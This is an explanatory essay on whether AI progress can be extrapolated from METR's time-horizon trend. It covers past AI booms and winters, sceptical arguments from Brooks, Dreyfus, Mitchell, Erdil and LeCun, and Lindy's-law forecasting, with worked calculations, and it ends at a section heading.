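# Extrapolating AI progress: the sceptical case, the role of hype, and the value of imperfect output

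## What is being extrapolated, and how earlier AI booms ended

Extrapolating AI progress means measuring how fast AI systems have improved and projecting that rate into the future. Forecasters do this to estimate when machines will match human workers. Companies and investors usually do it less formally when they decide how much to spend on data centres and chips. People disagree about whether these projections are reliable and how much of the excitement around AI rests on evidence.

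Much of the argument concerns one chart from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It tracks the "time horizon", the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models, at about 50 minutes. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Because the tasks changed, comparing the two figures gives only a rough idea of growth.

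People draw opposite conclusions from this curve. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", a claim that Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes and disputes. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that projections from the curve greatly overstate how long a task AI can handle in everyday research at OpenAI and Google. METR's own results are consistent with both readings. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving at work that a computer can check, but when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

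### The terms of the dispute

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare AI systems. A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by a constant percentage per period, and so doubles at regular intervals. A horizon that starts at *h* hours and doubles every *d* months reaches *h* × 2^(*t*/*d*) hours after *t* months. If *d* is 3.6, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, so the 27 hours measured in November 2026 would become roughly 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, in November 2027. This extrapolation holds only if the doubling time stays the same.

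An S-curve looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. In the standard form, the logistic curve, the percentage shortfall below the exponential it first resembles equals the percentage of the ceiling already reached. At 5% of the ceiling, the gap is 5%, which is easy to miss in noisy data. At the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, growth stops accelerating and the curve is half as high as the exponential.

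Extrapolation also depends on what the vertical axis measures. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that calling AI "improving exponentially" requires a scale on which each added unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always means the same amount of warmth. He thinks AI capability has no such scale. Hours of human work are a real unit, so a time horizon can double, but a model with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable.

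Hype is promotion that raises expectations above what the evidence available at the time supports. Whether a promise or forecast was hype therefore doesn't depend on whether it eventually comes true.

### Three claims that come apart

Arguments about AI's future often fail to separate three claims: that capabilities will keep rising, that people and firms will use those capabilities and gain economically, and that the likely profits justify current share prices and spending. METR's chart is evidence only about the kinds of capability its tasks test. To estimate an AI company's value from it, an investor also has to make assumptions about customers, costs and competitors, which METR does not measure.

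A person can accept one claim and reject the others. Roberto Pieraccini, a veteran speech-recognition researcher, does so in *The AI Illusion* (2026). He ranks language models among the most remarkable achievements in the history of computing and expects them to keep maturing, yet he counts "the illusion of *the market*" among five false beliefs surrounding them. Someone else might think models will stop improving tomorrow but expect years of economic gain as firms learn to use existing ones. A technology that enriches its users can still ruin its investors if competition pushes prices down or revenue arrives after the loans fall due.

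The history that sceptics appeal to mixes all three claims as well, and its failures were not all of one kind.

### Simon, Newell and Minsky

In a 1957 lecture, written with Allen Newell and published in *Operations Research* in 1958, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon made four predictions for the next ten years (reprinted at length on the blog Conversable Economist, 2020). He predicted that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, that one would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and that one would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of "qualitative statements".

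The chess prediction was thirty years early. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, on vastly more powerful hardware than Simon had. Computers now prove important new theorems too, again long after the deadline. The music prediction is harder to judge, since critics differ. The psychology prediction looks false rather than early, at least if it meant that programs would become the field's normal way of stating a theory. When a philosopher asked for the source of the chess prediction, Simon called the set of predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and added that he would repeat it in the same position (Rapaport and Simon 1998). That is hard to accept given the dates, but as a list of things computers would eventually do, the predictions have held up better than their reputation suggests.

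Simon had little evidence to go on and no measured series of results to extend. He cited the speed of research and a handful of programs, including one that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A and one that found proofs in logic, and he conceded that successful examples were "still very few". By 1982 a *Fortune* article had called this kind of reasoning the "first-step fallacy", in which researchers got a simple program to work and took it for the first step towards a useful thinking machine. The 1957 lecture is therefore better evidence against forecasting from impressive demonstrations than against extrapolating a measured trend.

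Almost every history of AI hype also includes Simon's prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, when Simon republished it in a book, and sometimes credit Newell as well. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced old AI forecasts to their sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, found it in a 1960 text by Simon alone. He also found that the surrounding passage is milder than the quotation. Simon expected people to keep many jobs, including rough manual work and face-to-face services, because they would retain a comparative advantage there. Muehlhauser takes this as a reason to doubt that Simon meant human-level machines. That seems too generous, since comparative advantage can leave work for people even when machines are able to do everything. The passage does show that Simon distinguished between what machines would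 be able to do and what they would be used for. His forecast of what they would be able to do by 1980 was still very wrong.

The most dramatic prediction of the period is too poorly sourced to rely on. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for *Life* magazine, Darrach (1970) quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as promising a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser collected further grounds for doubt. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot in the article, recalled that the laboratory was switching computers during Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything for him, although the article opens with a detailed scene of the robot at work. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky may still have said something of the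 sort, because he had a taste for provocation. Horgan (2026), in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, recalls a former associate's advice to use an outrageous remark only if Minsky said it three times.

Sceptics don't need the *Life* quotation. In 1967 Minsky wrote, under his own name, that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation means 25 or 30 years, that forecast also failed.

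The famous optimists expected human-level AI much sooner than most of their colleagues did. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, which Muehlhauser also reports, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. Even so, more than half expected it by 2022.

### The Lighthill report and the first winter

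An "AI winter" is a period when funding and interest collapse after AI fails to meet expectations. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) blames researchers who promised more than their technology could do. She points to funding cuts after two official reviews, one American and one British.

In 1966, the American review of machine translation found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of one doing so. The US government then cancelled its funding for translation projects. The British review was broader. The Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view, and he spent two months reading and corresponding. Lighthill (1973) concluded in the *Lighthill Report* that "in no part of the field" had discoveries produced the major impact once promised.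 He found that speech recognition worked only for tiny vocabularies and that translation had consumed "enormous sums" with little useful result.

Lighthill also gave a technical reason. As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine the items grows explosively, so methods that work on a tabletop of coloured blocks fail on anything larger. The programs that did work relied on large amounts of human knowledge about one narrow problem. He also noted that the wildest public claims had gone beyond what most researchers believed, but in 1972 respected scientists were still writing to him about an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines exceeding human intelligence by 2000.

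British funders and academics lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. In the United States, DARPA, the military research agency, also cut its AI funding around 1973. Historians disagree about how severe the AI winter was. Nils Nilsson, who helped build Shakey, counted roughly 1975 to 1985 as boom years. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy complained that Lighthill's report named many authors but no specific papers.

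Most of what Lighthill found missing now exists. Computers translate text, transcribe ordinary speech and read handwriting, which he had described as "completely out of reach". The promises made in these areas in the 1950s and 1960s were early, but the methods of the time would not have delivered them however long funders had waited. Lighthill was right about those methods, though a reader who took his report to describe a limit on computers in general would have been wrong.

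### The expert-systems boom

The next boom was in expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists to a narrow problem. This time the main promise was commercial usefulness, and it partly came true. According to a standard textbook account quoted by Muehlhauser, by 1986 a system called R1, which configured computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Governments joined in too, including Japan's, which ran a ten-year "Fifth Generation" project to build intelligent computers.

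Senior researchers were uneasy well before the boom ended. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel at which they warned each other that expectations were too high. Minsky was a doubter by then, and he and Roger Schank argued that expert systems mostly reused twenty-year-old programming techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. The systems could not learn, and people had to write and update their rules by hand.

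In 1987, demand collapsed for the specialised computers that ran many of these programs, as cheaper general-purpose machines caught up. Many of the companies were gone by the early 1990s, and Japan's project ended without producing the intelligent computers it had announced. R1's savings were still real, and customers had benefited from the technology even though its market was too small to support the money invested in it. The grander promise of diagnostic systems better than any doctor was at best decades early.

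### Speech recognition and radiology

Speech recognition failed more slowly. Pieraccini recalls that in the 1990s he and many colleagues believed natural spoken dialogue with machines was a few years away, and kept saying so "every year, for decades". In a collection of public statements from 1997 onwards, Bill Gates, then head of Microsoft, variously predicted that speech recognition would become mainstream by 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 or 2015. Pieraccini reckons that meeting the expectations took nearly thirty more years and "a completely different technology". The predictions were premature because the people making them, Pieraccini included, mistook steady improvement in one method for a sign that the goal was near.

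The newest case on the sceptics' list is a 2016 prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI. He said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years. Many retellings, including The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025), give only the five years, but Hinton also said that it might take ten. The forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* includes this hedge, slightly paraphrased, and Fortune (2026) also reports it. The ten-year deadline passed only recently, in November 2026.

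Hospitals still want radiologists. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Fortune that the number of radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years and that there is a "huge shortage". The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew by 55% between 2016 and 2025, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, cites a shortfall of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area, but this is weaker evidence because technicians operate the scanners, and Hinton was talking about the doctors who read the scans.

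In 2025 Hinton conceded that he had spoken too broadly, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He has a case on capability. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes systems that detect abnormalities, measure tumours and move urgent scans up the queue, and some that draft a preliminary interpretation. But his advice to stop training radiologists was plainly wrong, and might still have been wrong if image analysis had improved on schedule. The economist Joshua Gans, who found the 2016 talk compelling when he heard it, later worked out with his co-authors which tasks would remain for humans in the short and medium term: choosing which image to take, using images live during procedures, interpreting the machine's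 output, training it on new equipment, and overruling it when the patient's circumstances called for that.

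## The case against projecting recent gains forward

Failed predictions are a reason for caution, but most of the people who made them had no measured trend to extend. Anyone who objects to extending METR's curve today needs a reason to think it will bend. Sceptics have offered several reasons, which rest on different premises, so refuting one would not refute the others.

### Methods run out

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, uses the history of steam power to argue against projecting recent gains forward. In 1712 steam engines had one job, pumping water out of coal mines. More than fifty years later, a redesign with a separate condenser made them efficient enough to drive machinery, and a weaving factory no longer had to stand beside a fast river. Steamboats and locomotives followed. By about 1838 a steamship could carry enough coal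 to cross an ocean and still have room for a paying cargo. The steam turbine of 1884 let a power station burn coal in one place and supply electricity over a wide area. Then, around 1900, steam cars lost out to petrol ones, and steam never suited aeroplanes or rockets. Steam turbines still generate much of the world's electricity, but steam stopped being the best tool for new problems.

Brooks thinks the same may happen to neural networks, which learn by adjusting the connections between simple units, and to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts. He grants that both have had "tremendous success after success". But every earlier technology eventually gave way to another, so he sees no reason to bet that these two will solve whatever problem comes up next. He says "We do not know" when the methods will run out or how far they can go first.

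The history of steam helps an optimist about as much as a sceptic unless it can be used to date the slowdown. An engineer who predicted in 1770 that people would keep finding new uses for steam would have been right for more than a century. Mechanical power also kept improving after 1900, because the petrol engine was already available to replace steam. METR's chart is like a chart of mechanical power, since it records what the best systems can do, whatever method produced them. The curve will flatten only if present methods stop producing gains before a replacement is ready.

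Brooks says new technologies take decades of sustained work to become practical, so he wants researchers to work on successors to today's models now. Speech recognition is a better precedent for his argument than steam because, by Pieraccini's estimate, the field took nearly thirty years to find a method that worked. AI now has far more researchers and money than speech recognition had in the 1990s, and those researchers can use today's models to look for better methods. No one knows how much these advantages would shorten the wait.

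### The first step is not the journey

The charge of a first-step fallacy goes back to a talk by the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1972) quotes in *What Computers Can't Do*. Bar-Hillel said that people who get a computer to do something for the first time tend to think that only technical work remains. He said the step from not doing something at all to doing it a little is much smaller than the step from there to doing it well.

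Dreyfus thought Bar-Hillel was too generous in assuming that researchers were on the right road and had only misjudged its length. He replied that nobody can call something a first step without a reason to believe that more steps of the same kind would reach the goal, and that AI's steps might even lead away from it. He described one line of research as "tree-climbing with one's eyes on the moon". Another of his examples was a program by Ross Quillian that stored the meanings of words. It held definitions of only 50 or 60 words, while Minsky estimated that great intelligence would need a million facts. Whether the method could reach that scale depended on whether its data grew in proportion to the number of entries or exponentially, and Dreyfus could find no answer.

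A long run of measured improvement is a fairly good answer to Bar-Hillel, because models whose time horizon has grown from under an hour to more than a day can clearly do more than a little. Measured improvement isn't enough to answer Dreyfus, because someone climbing a tree to reach the moon can also measure every metre gained. A reply to him would have to show that progress on the measured tasks brings progress on other tasks that matter.

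Dreyfus's own claims about what machines could never do have held up poorly. He thought digital machines could not recognise human faces or artistic styles, because people do so without working through a list of features. Phones now recognise their owners' faces. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert (1968) mocked him for arguing that a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong, and by 2024 a Google DeepMind robot was beating amateurs at it. Dreyfus was largely right about the programs he examined, which worked from hand-written rules, but he was wrong to extend that judgement to digital computers in general.

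In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Melanie Mitchell (2021) restates the fallacy as the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. People greeted Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as steps towards something much bigger. She argues that the recurring obstacle to such hopes is common sense, by which she means everyday knowledge of space, time, causes and other people, and the ability to use it in unfamiliar situations. She also explains that good results can mislead, because a system may reach the right answers by a shortcut, a statistical pattern in its data that has little to do with the skill the test is supposed to measure.

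Mitchell, writing before ChatGPT, listed conversational companions with self-driving cars and household robots among the technologies that had proved much harder than expected. Fluent conversation arrived in late 2022, and GPT-3, which she had cited as a supposed first step, was a direct ancestor of the model behind it. She can reply that conversation isn't common sense. Still, the episode shows how hard it is to tell a dead end from a real first step while the work is going on.

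### Inputs are finite

Developers have improved their models partly by using more training data, chips, electricity and money each year, and none of these can grow exponentially forever. A budget of $500 billion that doubled every year would pass $100 trillion, close to the world's annual output, in under eight years. The inputs also depend on one another. If new models disappoint, investors stop paying for chips, and the resulting shortage slows the research that might have produced better models.

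This is the safest of the sceptical arguments about the long run, but it has done poorly as a short-run forecast, most clearly on training data. In 2022 researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated that developers would probably exhaust the stock of high-quality text before 2026. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference that training on ever more text would end because there is only one internet. GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released early in 2025, seemed to support his prediction, since it was expensive to run and only modestly better than earlier models. Within months OpenAI said it would stop offering the model to outside developers.

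The shortage of text may have been real, but METR's curve kept rising because developers had found other ways to improve their models. They used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and they let models compute for longer before replying.

Chips and electricity have also run short, at least for particular firms. In February 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was out of graphics processors and had to stagger the release of GPT-4.5. That November Satya Nadella of Microsoft said the company risked having chips it could not plug in for lack of power. Neither shortage halted the trend. The effect of a shortage of money is untested, because the companies building the largest models have kept raising their spending.

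A shortage of one input stops progress only if nobody finds a way to use less of it or replace it. Sceptics can fairly answer that replacements have limits too. For example, letting models compute for longer eased the shortage of text but increased demand for chips and electricity.

### Trends without a known cause

From the mid-1990s to 2007 the Spanish economy grew by about 3.5% a year, sustained by cheap credit and a building boom. Both had gone by 2009, and Spain did not regain its 2008 output until 2017. An observer in 2009 who treated the financial crisis as a blip and projected the old growth rate forward would have expected output to rise by roughly 40% in ten years. A trend lasts only as long as its causes, so a forecaster who doesn't know them has little idea when the trend will stop.

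No accepted theory explains why METR's time horizon should double every few months. Better computing power, training methods and the software around the models have all contributed, but nobody knows exactly how much each one matters or how long the gains from it will continue.

One alternative is to ignore past rates of progress and ask how hard each task is. Ege Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, recommends estimating this from the computing power of the human brain, the training data available, and how hard it is to tell a system whether it has succeeded. He shows that people have forecast badly when they assumed future AI would resemble the AI of their day. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne expected computers to do well where a programmer could write rules for every contingency, but deep learning then removed the need for those rules. A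 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, by the researcher Andrew Ng, had no entry for programming, mathematics or image generation.

Erdil finds the same mistake in economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Roughly, the calculation starts with the 20% of tasks that language models could affect and assumes that automating 23% of those would be cost-effective, which gives 4.6% of all tasks. If costs on these tasks fall by 15%, productivity on them rises by 17.6%, which raises overall productivity by about 0.8% (4.6% of 17.6%). Erdil considers this reasonable for a better version of current chatbots, but the estimate leaves out everything that only later systems will be able to do.

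Erdil's own estimate starts from the brain, which proves that human-level intelligence is possible with a known amount of computation. The brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so over thirty years, or about a billion seconds, it performs about 10²⁴. The largest training runs had passed that figure by 2025. Erdil says that for most tasks developers also have as much data as a person takes in while growing up, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

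Evolution used at most 10⁴⁵ operations to find that algorithm, a limit Erdil takes from thermodynamics. AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total, and he expects a thousandfold increase by 2030. If the search is equally likely to succeed at any power of ten between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, that increase covers three of the fifteen powers, which gives a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, leaving a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He adds that the true figure should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

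The 10% depends on the assumption that the probability is spread evenly over powers of ten, and a different assumption would give a very different answer. Erdil's argument also offers little support for expecting a slowdown. He concludes that extrapolation *underestimates* progress, because most of AI's future economic value lies in tasks that it can't yet do. He also accepts that extending the trend is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI already does at some minimal level, and METR's tasks are largely of that kind. Not knowing the cause of a trend is a reason for wider error bars in both directions, since AI's line could break upwards instead of downwards as Spain's did.

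### A missing ingredient

Other sceptics think language models lack something that more of the same training will not supply, perhaps the ability to learn on the job. A new employee picks up a firm's habits over months, but a deployed model normally keeps the same internal settings however often a user corrects it, and retains lessons mainly as stored text.

The programmer Taylor Lunt makes a related argument about memory in *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025). Lunt compares a language model to a person who must stop every ten seconds, write down one word, and then forget everything except the words on the page. Lunt argues that such a system can recall and calculate but can't make the unexpected connections behind good jokes and scientific breakthroughs. The comparison exaggerates the forgetting. When a model produces a new word, it can use stored results from processing the earlier words,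 as well as the words themselves. But those results don't change the model's weights, so the point about learning over months still holds.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the missing ingredient in AI is a "world model", a system that learns how the physical world behaves and predicts the results of actions. He founded a company, AMI Labs, to pursue this approach, so he has a stake in being right. *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, covers a talk he gave in Seoul in October. He said that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most information about the real world is much harder to predict. His evidence was that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

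*Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026) reports that LeCun and Randall Balestriero also posted a study in late October, claiming that a small model with well-chosen data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If they are right, their approach is more efficient for that purpose, but this wouldn't show that language models can't achieve it too.

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, took it as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*, reports LeCun's objection that it is odd to call an AI superintelligent when it still can't drive. By the end of the month he was repeating that training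 on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, according to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). The proof gave him no reason to revise his view, because he had already conceded mathematics to AI in October. His claim also covers only training on text alone, and developers now train leading models on images and on practice at tasks as well.

Mathematics was never the best place to look for what AI still lacks. Mitchell wrote in 2021 that hard mathematical problems are relatively easy for machines compared with seeing, walking and making sense of a scene. Erdil, for a similar reason, expected AI to master scientific reasoning before physical skills. Progress has followed that order so far. In *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026), Steve Newman, who thinks AI progress is "racing along", wrote in September that virtually all of the visible gains were in knowledge work. Robots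 were mostly confined to test facilities and demonstration videos, and a video might show the only success in a hundred attempts.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave reasons not to generalise from it. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work over months. He and Claude relied on Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and on a library of more than two million lines of formalised mathematics, and medicine has nothing comparable. Marcus likened the result to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, a feat of brute force that led to little else. He did not revise his views, and says he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields.

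The comparison with Deep Blue is strained, since Deep Blue could only play chess and Claude is a general-purpose model. Marcus's point about verification is better. He thinks formal checking is straightforward in mathematics and difficult elsewhere, which puts him closer to his opponents than the tone of the argument suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Yudkowsky wrote that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He and Marcus disagree about how much that covers. Yudkowsky argues, in effect, that making AI better at making AI is testable, and that gains there could spread to everything else. METR's results support Marcus's view for now, since models improved at checkable work but still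 failed to design useful evaluations. They don't settle whether enough of AI research is checkable for Yudkowsky to be right.

People who believe AI is missing an ingredient rarely state in advance what a system without it will be unable to do. Dreyfus thought machines could not separate the essential from the inessential, Mitchell named common sense, and LeCun names an understanding of the physical world. These are all plausible, but when a machine passes a test that seemed to require the ingredient, a sceptic can always decide that it was a poor test. LeCun's example of a car that drives everywhere is at least something people could check.

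### Ending some day and ending before a stated level

Hardly anyone in this dispute thinks that AI capability can grow exponentially forever. Expecting exponential growth to end eventually doesn't contradict any forecast, because forecasts are about reaching a particular level, usually by a particular date. For example, a forecast might be that AI will handle tasks that take a skilled person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. Starting from 27 hours, the horizon has to double log₂(2000/27) ≈ 6.2 times. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about 22 months, until the autumn of 2028.

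A sceptic who denies that AI will reach this level has to argue that the curve will level off within the next six doublings. If it levelled off after ten, models would already be handling tasks that take a person almost fourteen years. Disputing only the date requires predicting no more than a slowdown. If each doubling took a year, AI would reach the same level in early 2033.

Brooks says he doesn't know when current methods will run out, so his argument doesn't contradict the forecast level of capability or the forecast date. The budget that doubles every year would take nearly eight years to reach the scale of the world economy, so if a lack of money ends the trend before 2028, the more likely cause is that investors lose patience. LeCun does deny that text alone can produce human-level intelligence, but a model could do a year's programming without reaching that level.

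Lunt predicted that by the end of 2027, AI will not outperform most AI researchers or coders, it will have generated no important scientific breakthroughs except by accident, and people will broadly acknowledge that language models are reaching a plateau. The plateau could still appear by then, but the Riemann proof already counts heavily against the prediction about breakthroughs, unless one gives Alpöge nearly all the credit.

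## The case for expecting the trend to continue

Lunt at least names a date by which progress should stall. Many people who say that all exponential growth ends give no date, which annoys the blogger Scott Alexander. He answered them in May 2026 in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He grants that every exponential eventually turns into an S-curve, or sigmoid, but denies that this helps much in predicting the next few years.

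### Calling the bend too early

Alexander lists trends that continued after forecasters predicted they would end. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would soon level off, but they kept falling. The World Energy Outlook, an annual report from the International Energy Agency, repeatedly projected that solar installations would level off while they continued to grow. His top example is a Wharton team that fitted flattening curves to METR's data early in 2026, shortly before a new model exceeded their projections.

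Birth rates are his best example, because everyone knows they can't fall below zero. The UN's demographers were right that the decline had to end, and in South Korea it may have ended in 2025, but knowing the limit didn't help them predict when the decline would end.

But Alexander chose these cases because the forecasters had all erred in the same direction. A sceptic could instead choose Spain before 2008, or airspeed records, which stopped rising in 1976 and which Alexander himself discusses. To find out which mistake is more common, someone would have to pick a set of trends before knowing how they turned out.

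Alexander also argues that anyone who says AI will never reach some worrying level must either model the process or accept a default forecast. Modelling it means having figures for how fast data centres are growing and algorithms are improving, and being able to say where existing models, such as the AI Futures Project's, go wrong. A sceptic who won't do that is treating AI as a black box, and Alexander thinks there is a standard forecast for black boxes. He applies this even to Brooks's "We do not know", which he thinks still implies some odds.

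### Lindy's law

He proposes Lindy's law as the default, which he states as "a process will continue about as long as it's continued already". He explains it with two geysers. According to signs beside them, one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other ten minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers should expect only the second to erupt within the hour. For the first to erupt that soon, the visitor would have to have arrived by chance in the last hour of a 100,000-year wait.

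The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott put this reasoning into mathematical form in a 1993 paper in *Nature*. Suppose a trend has lasted *a* years when someone looks at it, and call its total life, which nobody knows, *T*. If the observer has no reason to think the moment is special, the fraction of the trend's life already past, *a*/*T*, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within *t* more years if *T* is less than *a* + *t*, which is the same as *a*/*T* being greater than *a*/(*a* + *t*). The chance of that is

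1 − *a*/(*a* + *t*) = *t*/(*a* + *t*).

For the second geyser, *a* is 10 minutes and *t* is 60, so the chance of an eruption within the hour is 60/70, or 86%. For the first geyser, the chance is about one in a billion. Gott had tried the idea on the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old when he visited in 1969. He gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

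The formula equals one half when *t* equals *a*, so a trend's median remaining life is its current age. Like many others, Alexander dates AI's "scaling era" from 2019, which made the trend seven years old. The formula then gives a median of seven more years and a 2/9 (22%) chance that the trend ends within two.

He calls the seven years an average, but strictly it is the median. The mean is infinite because the formula gives so much weight to very long lives. The range is also wide, with the middle 95% of outcomes running from about two months to 273 years.

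### How old is the trend?

The estimated chance that the trend will end within two years depends heavily on when it began. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. If the trend began then, it was about 1.7 years old in May 2026, and the estimate is 2/(1.7 + 2), or roughly 55%. Counting from 2012, when neural networks began winning image-recognition contests, gives a much lower figure.

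| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance it ends by May 2028 | Median end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks win at image recognition, 2012 | about 14 years | 13% | about 2040 |
| "Scaling era", 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 2033 |
| First reasoning model, September 2024 | about 1.7 years | about 55% | early 2028 |

Alexander's wording favours the latest date, around 2024. He says to count from the last time the trend changed shape, and there is good evidence that it changed then. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four capability measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

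The 22% and the 55% are answers to different questions, because AI has been improving for a long time but at the present pace only since reasoning models arrived. If the present pace ends, progress might fall back to the older one instead of stopping. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, puts the older pace at about a threefold increase in the time horizon each year, against tenfold now. At threefold, models would not be able to do tasks that take a person a working year until autumn 2030, two years later than at tenfold. The pace could also speed up again.

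Having to choose a start date seriously weakens Lindy's law as a neutral default. The law was attractive because it required no knowledge of what drives AI, but the choice depends on whether reasoning models began a new process or continued an old one, which is a question about causes. The law also assumes that today is a random moment in the trend, whereas people write essays about a trend when it is most conspicuous, which may well be near its steepest point.

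Counting from the later start date, the fast pace had lasted 26 months by November 2026. It needed to last another 22 for AI to manage year-long tasks by autumn 2028, and the formula gives a 26/48, or 54%, chance of that. Counting from 2019 raises the chance to about 80%. Even with the later start date, someone who knew nothing about AI except its record would have no grounds for dismissing the forecast.

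### More computing power and better algorithms

Alexander offers Lindy's law as a fallback for people who distrust every account of the causes. He thinks it is better to understand the process, and reports that the forecasters who try to do so expect developers to keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years.

Their models usually use "effective compute", the number of operations in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A new algorithm that gets the same result from a third of the operations counts as a threefold gain. Effective compute can therefore keep growing even if only one of these factors does.

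In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and has access to figures that outsiders have to estimate. He says the company trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates have typically been too high.

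If he is right, the argument from finite inputs is weaker in the short run than it looks, because capabilities could keep rising for a while after budgets stopped doubling. Chips would still matter, since researchers need a lot of compute to test their ideas. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Some apparent algorithmic progress may also come from growth in computing power, because certain methods help only in large training runs. Tom Davidson, in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and another in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. Matching the newer model with the 2025 algorithms would take 10²⁶ operations, so the new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company ran the new algorithms with only 10²⁵ operations,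 the old ones would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, so the gain would be only 2.5 times. Davidson guesses that the real overestimate is small, because companies probably compare models only a few months apart.

### AI that helps to build AI

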